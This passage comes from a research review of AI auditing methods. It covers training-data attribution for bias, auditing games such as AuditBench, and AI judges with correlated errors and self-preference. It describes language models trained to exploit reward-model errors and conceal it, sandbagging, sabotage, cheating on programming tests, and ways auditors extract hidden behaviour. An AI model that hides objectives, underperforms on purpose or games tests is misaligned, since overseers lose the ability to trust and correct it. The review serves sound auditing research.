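|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 German bank customers | Age | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| 48,000 census records | Sex | Men with bachelor's degrees in private-sector jobs | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| 72,548 police stops in New York | Race | Black people under 25, stopped outdoors, who did not fit a relevant description | 16.9% | 25.6% |

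Most of the older women in the German data were labeled as good credit risks, and removing them made the model's predictions depend less on age. But those labels may have been correct. The paper defines a "root cause" as any subset whose removal reduces the bias without reversing it, so even accurate records of people who repaid their loans can qualify. Gopher can locate the records from which a model learned an association, but someone still has to check whether those records are wrong or unrepresentative.

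The reported reduction may also be too large. Gopher considered more than 13,000 candidate descriptions of the German data, each with up to four conditions. It chose among them by their estimated effect on the same test set that Pradhan and colleagues used to report the results. A test set drawn from 1,000 customers is small, so the reduction could be smaller for new customers.

An inaccurate influence estimate can make an audit miss a major source of bias, as probably happened with the census data. Its income figures for married people describe the whole household, and it contains more married men than married women, which makes men appear to earn more. According to Pradhan and colleagues, removing all married people, about 47% of the data, removes the bias almost completely. Gopher did not list this group, which they attribute to its low score. But a group that makes up 47% of the data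 and accounts for nearly all the bias should score about 2, compared with 1.5 for the top subset in the table. The score was probably low because the influence function greatly underestimated real effects on the neural network they used for this dataset, even though the network had only ten hidden units.

### D3M: removing the images that harm the worst-served group

Photographs have no columns to search. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK to score images one by one. Their goal is to raise worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group for which it does worst. One of their tasks is to label celebrities as young or old. Young women and old men outnumber old women and young men by four to one in the training data, so a model can score well by using sex as a shortcut. D3M needs group labels only for a small validation set:

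1. Compute TRAK scores for the validation images and average them within each group *g*, which gives the effect *τ*(*g*)ᵢ of training image *i* on that group.
2. Combine the effects, giving more weight to groups with a higher average loss *ℓ*_*g*:

   *A*ᵢ = Σ exp(*ℓ*_*g*) *τ*(*g*)ᵢ / Σ exp(*ℓ*_*g*)

3. Remove every training image for which *A*ᵢ is negative, and retrain.

Suppose the average losses are 1.2 for old women, 0.9 for young men, 0.3 for old men and 0.2 for young women. The groups then get weights of about 40%, 29%, 16% and 15%. An image with effects of −2, −1, +1 and +2 on these groups has an unweighted average effect of zero, but its *A*ᵢ is about −0.64, so D3M removes it.

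Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks with known shortcuts. One was the age task. The others were recognising blond hair (94% of the blond people were women), telling land birds from water birds, and judging how two sentences are logically related. The table shows worst-group accuracy. It includes plain balancing, done either by discarding examples until all groups are the same size or by drawing equally from every group during training.

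| | Age | Blond hair | Birds | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Balancing by discarding | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Balancing by resampling | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| D3M without any group labels | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

On the three image tasks, balancing produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the imbalance was a major cause of the errors. On the sentences, balancing made almost no difference, while D3M raised accuracy by nearly nine points. For the age task, D3M could debias the classifier by removing about 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, still a fifth of the data, whereas discarding images to equalise the groups would remove 30,000. Resampling matched D3M's accuracy without permanently discarding any images, but it requires a group label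 for every training image.

The removed images suggest that the age data had problems besides imbalance. Jain and colleagues used the dataset's other annotations to find the kinds of image with the most harmful scores. These included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of the images had wrong labels. Removing all images of the five most harmful kinds raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. D3M raised it more by selecting images individually, but a person can read the list of kinds and decide to correct the labels instead.

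The version of D3M without group labels also has to find the slices. It arranges the TRAK scores in a table with one row per validation image and finds the direction in which the rows differ most. This separates images on which the model relies on different training examples, whereas slice discovery algorithms such as Domino group images by appearance and errors. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, D3M separated tench (a kind of fish) shown with people from tench shown alone, and cooked cauliflower from uncooked. For the sentence task, the researchers chose the direction by inspection instead of automatically. D3M also needs a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues typically trained 100 models, each on half of the data, to compute the scores.

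### When balancing helps

To test whether an imbalance causes a bias, a researcher can change the mix of training examples, keep everything else the same and retrain. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes experiments that come close to this. The researchers trained networks in two stages, first the whole network and then only its last layer on separate data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in each stage between 0.05 and 1, without changing the total number of examples. The second stage significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when its data was better balanced than the first stage's.

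The strength of the association also affects how much rebalancing helps. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which each digit usually appeared in its own colour. Rebalancing helped more when colour matched digit more consistently. It works well in experiments like these because the researchers know what the shortcut is and have a label for it.

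Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found a case in which balancing the training data did not help. They trained networks to recognise objects in the COCO image collection and actions in another, imSitu. They then measured "leakage", the accuracy with which a second network predicted from the first one's outputs whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Guessing would give 50%. Even a fair model has some leakage if, for example, women appear with plates more often than men do, so the researchers calculated the leakage to expect from the correct labels with random mistakes added. They call any leakage above this level "bias amplification". They then removed images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women.

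| | Training images | Leakage | Expected leakage | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks use unlabelled features. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so such a network will predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking. They did not test this explanation by labelling the children and balancing again.

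The measurements are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Balancing reduced leakage on COCO by seven points, but the expected leakage fell by as much. Some of the amplification may also come from how the researchers measured it, because they gave the second network the model's numerical scores but calculated the expected leakage from yes-or-no labels, which carry less information. Leakage is not a difference in error rates, so these results don't contradict the gains in worst-group accuracy that Jain and colleagues found.

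Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, looked at accuracy directly. Their networks judged whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would be right half the time. They first trained each network on 7,000 people from just one of the dataset's four racial categories. The table shows the accuracy of ArcFace, the most accurate of the four methods they tried, averaged over five runs:

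| Trained on | Tested on African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

For Asian and Indian faces, training on African or Caucasian faces worked better than training on faces from the same category. This may be partly because the training photographs of Asian and Indian faces were unsuitable, since the faces filled more of the frame than in the test photographs.

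Gwilliam and colleagues then tried 89 mixes of the four categories, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. With equal shares of each category, the accuracies were 71.7%, 71.7%, 80.7% and 75.3%, in the same order as in the table. With 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other categories, the accuracies were 73.0%, 71.8%, 79.3% and 75.2%. The variance of the four accuracies, their measure of bias, fell from 13.5 to 8.2, while the average hardly changed.

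This is weaker evidence than the results for single categories. Replacing about 84 of the African people in that mix with Indian people raised the variance from 8.2 to 12.2. Such a small change is unlikely to have that large an effect, so chance probably explains a good part of the differences between similar mixes. The experiment does show that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, since accuracy for Caucasian faces remained nine points higher than for African and Asian faces.

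Two medical studies also gave mixed results. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), one type of model showed less sex bias when it trained on equal numbers of men and women, but gaps persisted when only 5% of the patients were women. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) examined models that predict patients' demographics from tissue slides. Balancing the training data lowered the average AUC for race only from 0.662 to 0.644 and largely preserved the order of the groups. The models did worse on White patients than on Black patients, although they had trained on more White patients.

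An auditor therefore cannot infer from an imbalance alone that correcting it will remove a bias. Alloula and colleagues proposed the separation between groups inside a model as a predictor, which may help. But *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that the field still has no theory for predicting what a change in the data will do, so fixing bias remains a matter of trial and error. In a convincing trial, the auditor would retrain the model several times with different seeds and include a control in which the same number of examples is removed at random. Without the control, the auditor could mistake the effect of a smaller dataset for the effect of a balanced one.

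Balancing also leaves wrong labels in place. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a test that builds altered training sets to show how label bias affects a particular prediction.

### How accurate the scores are

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors that each of TRAK's approximations introduces. Treating the network as linear can produce an error as large as the influence itself, so the sizes of the scores and their exact ranking are unreliable. But a training example with a strong influence on an output still gets a much higher score than an unrelated one, unless the random projection reduces the gradients to too few dimensions.

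They demonstrated this on a small model with 200 weights, where they could calculate true influence by retraining. They compared the influence of training examples on identical test examples, which should be strong, with their influence on unrelated ones, which should be weak. The table shows the 5th percentile of the strong influences divided by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means the two sets hardly overlap.

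| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.66 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 75% | 1.42 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, gradients shortened to 10% | 0.42 |

No percentage is safe in every case, because the length TRAK needs also depends on the strength of the signal in the data. The main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many modern networks, but experiments on ordinary photographs gave similar results. A test example identical to a training example is also the easiest case to detect.

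These findings support using TRAK to shortlist influential examples. They give less support to D3M's rule of removing every example with a negative score, because many scores will be close to zero and could easily have the wrong sign. Jain and colleagues found that the rule removes slightly more examples than is best. The strongest evidence for D3M is the accuracy of the retrained models, which doesn't depend on whether each score was right.

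Another family of methods follows the training run step by step. To estimate what would have happened if training had skipped an example at one step, these methods start with the change that the example made to the weights and calculate how later steps would have altered it. For a run that ends with weights *θ*_*T*, the standard formula estimates the change in the loss on a test example *z* as

*η*ₛ × ∇*ℓ*(*θ*_*T*, *z*)ᵀ × [∏ (*I* − *η*ₜ*H*ₜ)] × ∇*ℓ*(*θ*ₛ, *z*ᵢ)

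Here *s* is the skipped step, *z*ᵢ is the training example, *η*ₜ is the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at step *t*), *H*ₜ is the Hessian at step *t*, *I* is the identity matrix, and the product runs over the later steps.

The formula assumes that the developer trained the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the current gradient. Most modern models train with AdamW, which also uses a running average of past gradients and rescales the adjustment for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with the results of retraining. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

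| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right formula helped in every case, but the correlation for Llama at the higher learning rate was still only 0.28. Each step adds an approximation error, which is larger when the learning rate is high. These errors accumulate over the steps that follow an example, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. To apply the formula, an auditor needs a record of the training run, including the order of the examples and the learning rate at each step.

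Different methods can also identify different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company that wanted to blame a data supplier for a bias, for example, could try several methods and publish the most convenient result. This would be harder if the company had to name its method in advance and confirm the result by retraining.

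### Language models

Attribution is much harder for large language models. Methods such as TRAK need a gradient for every training example, which takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. For a model trained on most documents only once, computing the gradients alone would take roughly as much computation as the original training. Retraining the full model to check the attribution would take as much again, and one retrained model is not enough to separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed.

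Ley and colleagues argue that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to produce any statistically significant change in a model, so the influence of a single document may not be well defined. It makes more sense to measure the influence of a group, such as all the text from one website or all the documents about lending. Someone then has to choose the groups, and a poor choice could spread the documents that caused the error across many of them.

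The evidence that attribution works at this scale is also new. Park and colleagues tried TRAK on a language model with 300 million weights, but only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for attribution in the main run. It tests whether they retrieve the training text with a known property, and which approximation does so most reliably.

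Fine-tuning is a more practical target because it uses far less data, and the developer can repeat it from the same starting model. Some researchers also suspect that the biases in loan and hiring decisions arose during fine-tuning. An auditor could measure the difference in the log-odds of approval between the two versions of each application, average it over many pairs, and look for the fine-tuning examples that increase the average. Repeating the fine-tuning without those examples would then show whether they contributed to the difference.

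An outside auditor usually has neither the model's gradients nor its training data. If the company publishes the weights but not the training data, the auditor can estimate how a given text would have affected the model, but cannot tell whether the model trained on it. The auditor could instead study an open model with public training data, as *Under the Influence* did, but a cause found there might not apply to the model being audited. Access to the training data can help even without attribution scores. For example, in some audits of models with planted flaws, teams could search the data directly.

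## Auditing agents tested on models with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a language model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) as a way to check whether audits work. The games resemble the tests with planted biases in vision models and loan decisions, but the language models have usually also learned to deny their flaws.

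### A model that exploits its grader

The flaw in the 2025 game involved a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers often use one because training on ratings requires far more of them than people can give. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model wrongly gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model can learn to add chocolate that users don't want.

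Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the three stages of training on another language model, Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 errors of this kind in reward models.
2. Train it to exploit most of the errors, but leave five out of the training.
3. Train it not to reveal what it is doing.

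The replicated model also began to exploit the five errors it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just separate habits. Before the third stage, it readily explained its behaviour when questioned, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, since this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. People also cannot play again once they know the answer.

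Two black-box tricks sometimes got the original model to reveal something about the reward model's errors. It did this in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a text about "the assistant". At the higher rate, 20 samples would give a 91% chance of at least one revealing answer. Both tricks failed almost completely on the replicated model, possibly because it had a different base model or because its last two training stages used a different method.

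### Anthropic's auditing agents

Agents can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three:

- The investigator chats with the target model, searches its training data and examines its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs.
- The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
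- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many transcripts that it flags.

The investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis. To counter this, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the combining agent would still have to recognise which run was right. Both rates may also be lower on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same target model.

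Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were key to winning the game. In a 781-turn run whose record Anthropic published, the agent began with ordinary conversation and noted the model's odd habits, such as promoting bottled water. By turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data for the habits, found more than 175 matches and came across an invented Oxford study of reward models. By turn 132 it suspected instead that the model had been trained on fictional research. Much later, a semantic search found descriptions of at least 25 more behaviours.

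The rest of the run went less well. The final report lists 139 behaviours, although the documents had described only 52 errors. It lists bottled water twice and includes habits common to many language models, such as giving several examples when one is enough. The agent also noticed odd behaviour in conversations about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought research on reward models could not explain. It concluded with 95% confidence that the model had learned from coordinated fabrications across many fields. At least some of this has a simpler explanation, which is that a model that has learned to add voting reminders to its answers may also add them to answers about sewing.

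According to its first notes, the agent started with the information that the target had "intentional alignment issues" and had trained against a reward model. An auditor of a real model has no such hints and has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 target models because results from one may not apply to others. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they made four versions of the model by combining two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model to conceal it.

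Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model either on 40,000 invented documents that described it or on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They report that the models trained on documents then admitted the behaviour in about 51% of tests, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. The milder method of concealment trained the models on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter method, KTO, also penalised confessions and lowered both rates to about 2% or less.

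The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to name ten behaviours that the target might have. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The experiment ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on each target, for a total of 11,648 runs.

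Three of the tools change how the target produces text. In text completion, the target continues a plain piece of text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

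| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a general-purpose auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different results across targets. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stricter concealment. Its overall average of 58.0% therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. The hardest targets were the conversation-trained models with the stricter concealment. No tool raised the agent's success rate on them by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools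 lowered it.

Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it resembles their training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. A flaw that arises by accident usually doesn't come from such documents, so the lower figure may be a better estimate of how well the tool would work on real flaws.

Tools that examine the target's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment. They lowered it by between three and four percentage points with the stricter concealment.

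### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's results.

One reason was that the agent barely used these tools. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. Scaffolding helped because it made the agent try many prompts at once.

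Some tools drew the agent away from better methods. With Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it went on to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. This helped it find a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with the reports and 17 without them. But the number of runs in which it found a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Steering the target towards honesty caused false leads, because the steered model often admitted to faults that it didn't have.

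The agent also sometimes misread the right evidence. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features found some related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

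The agent in these tests was a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Which of the planted flaws are biases

Most of the 14 behaviours are general faults rather than biases in the sense of a shift tied to an attribute of the input. Flattering everyone and inventing citations, for example, do not depend on who is asking. The closest to a social bias is "contextual optimism", in which the target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats other users normally. Three others favour a side: a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about AI regulation and a tendency to promote itself.

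The exploited errors in the 2025 game are closer to statistical bias. For example, according to the investigator's report, the model asked for tips in German answers and avoided asking questions in French ones. These behaviours depend on an attribute of the input, but they don't put German or French speakers at much of a disadvantage. No behaviour in either project made a model treat job applicants or patients differently by sex or race, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would find such a bias.

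Contextual optimism is still relevant because, like a hiring bias, it is visible only when the auditor compares the right groups. With chat alone the agent rarely found it, and tools for examining internal activity didn't help. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the target is asked to write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder concealment. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent an attribute to vary, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. This method may work less well on a bias that the model absorbed from ordinary text, because nothing in the training would have made the attribute stand out.

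### Making a copy confess

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, an October 2026 study, propose auditing a copy of the target instead. They tested this on the 14 document-trained AuditBench models with the milder concealment:

1. Ask the target a set of ordinary questions that have nothing to do with the audit.
2. Train a fresh copy of the original Llama model to imitate its answers, including the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each point.
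3. Question the copy about itself at several stages of this training.

The copies confessed much more often than the targets did, averaging 65% against 22% under the instructions that produced the most confessions. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers without a list of possible behaviours. It named at least the general topic of the flaw 78% of the time from the copies' answers and 38% of the time from the targets'.

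Prasanna and colleagues think that a copy learns about the flaw faster than it learns to hide it. For some behaviours, confessions rose and then fell as training continued, which fits this explanation. Removing every answer that displayed the flaw made no significant difference, so the copies did not simply infer the flaw from examples of it. The copy of the model that grows more enthusiastic over a conversation described that behaviour in over 80% of its answers, although the training data contained only single replies, which cannot show enthusiasm building up.

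They counted each copy's highest confession rate at any stage of training but measured each target only once, which favours the copies. A control suggests this explains little of the difference. When the copies imitated a model with no planted flaw, their highest rate was 1.5% or less for 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, it was 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for copies of the flawed models.

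The gains were much smaller when the copy was a smaller Llama model or the target had learned the stricter concealment. The method also depends on the target having some ability to describe its flaw. The researchers therefore used only document-trained models, because models trained on conversations rarely described their behaviour even before they learned to conceal it. A model that has picked up a lending bias from past decisions may be more like the conversation-trained models, in which case its copy would reveal little about the bias.

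Another new tool describes the target's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activity from it. The first model earns more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. On the model from the 2025 game, agents with these descriptions found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the training data. The descriptions can get details wrong, so an auditor has to confirm them in some other way.

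### How often auditors accuse a sound model

AuditBench measures recall, the share of real flaws that an auditor finds, but not the false-positive rate. All 56 models have a planted flaw, and even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested two harmless models as well as three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, though not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

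*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. An auditor can try to expose this by training or prompting a model to do better, since a large improvement suggests that it was holding back. But some models that were not holding back also improved, so an auditor who treated improvement as proof would have wrongly accused them.

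### Flaws that nobody planted

Some of AuditBench's models also had an accidental flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 audit records for behaviour they had not planted. In 20.3% of the records, the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. Nearly all the affected models had been trained in the stricter form of concealment. In the data for that training stage, an average of 11.2% of the examples mistakenly presented a user's message as the right answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts.

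This audit traced an unplanted fault from its discovery to a cause in the training data, which retraining confirmed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

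In 2026 Anthropic also described CHIVE, a pipeline that systematically looks for behaviour that nobody planted. It collects 30 answers to each prompt and has a model flag anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt to find what causes the behaviour. When the researchers asked models to predict the results of such edits, models with interpretability tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

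Cases like these show that auditors can find natural flaws, but not what share of them they find, because researchers have a complete list only of the flaws they planted. Planted flaws may also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in a recognisable way, while a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

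Uncertainty about what share of flaws an auditor would find in future systems matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw and an auditor never raises false alarms. If it finds 87% of flaws, as the best tool did on the easiest AuditBench models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 5%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems.

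Planting more kinds of flaw would make the test broader, but someone has to think of each one first. Flaws that someone notices after a model's release can show what its audit missed, but others may go unnoticed.

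## Why one model can fail as the auditor of another

AI auditors propose attributes to test, write test inputs, judge whether answers are right and interpret results. A poor proposal wastes a test or misses a bias, but a poor judgment becomes part of the audit's findings. Most failures researchers have documented involve judgment.

### Shared errors

An auditor without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether the target model is right. If the two models make the same mistake, the auditor will mark a wrong answer as correct.

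Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Some of this agreement may be harmless. For example, a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error.

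Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for this:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. *c*_exp is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so *c*_exp is 65.3%. If the real models agree on 80% of questions, *κ* is about 0.42. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

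Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected the judged models' accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge's correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its abilities, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

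Shared errors can hide a bias if they are concentrated in one group. Here is an invented example:

| | True error rate | Share of those errors the auditor also makes | Error rate the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Group B | 30% | 67% | 10% |

The true gap is 20 points, but the auditor reports a gap of 2. This could happen if both models were trained on little text in group B's dialect and misread it in the same way.

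The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' test of résumé screening. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation probably comes from the human ratings, because an odd human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction. Even so, one language model seems to be a weak check on another's judgment of résumés.

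### Choosing an auditor from another company

Using an auditor from a different company helps less than one might expect. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company on the first leaderboard agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated any connection between them.

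More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five bands by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its band from different developers. A company that picks the most accurate auditor available may therefore get one that shares many of the target's errors, especially if the target is also among the best models.

Adding more auditors doesn't help if they all miss the same faults. If three auditors each miss 20% of faults independently, a majority vote will miss about 10%, but it will still miss 20% if their misses are identical. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and target against known answers, because a judge's error rate on one model may not apply to another.

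An audit with paired inputs avoids much of this problem because it counts changed decisions, which doesn't require judging which decision is right. The auditor's associations can still affect which attributes it proposes and which images or texts it creates. This may be one reason SAIA did worse on biases that go against common associations.

### Preference for its own answers

A model may also judge its own answers too generously. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked about patient care. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one.

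A model might rank its own answer first because the answer really is the best, so the researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave it. If the others rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1.5 places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see the models' names, so hiding the names is not a remedy.

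Differences in judging skill could account for part of the 1.22 places. A strong model that judges well may rank its own good answers higher than weaker judges do. A weak model that ranks almost at random will put its own poor answers near the middle, which is higher than they deserve. But differences in skill would have little effect on models whose answers rank in the middle, so they are unlikely to explain why all eight models showed the bias.

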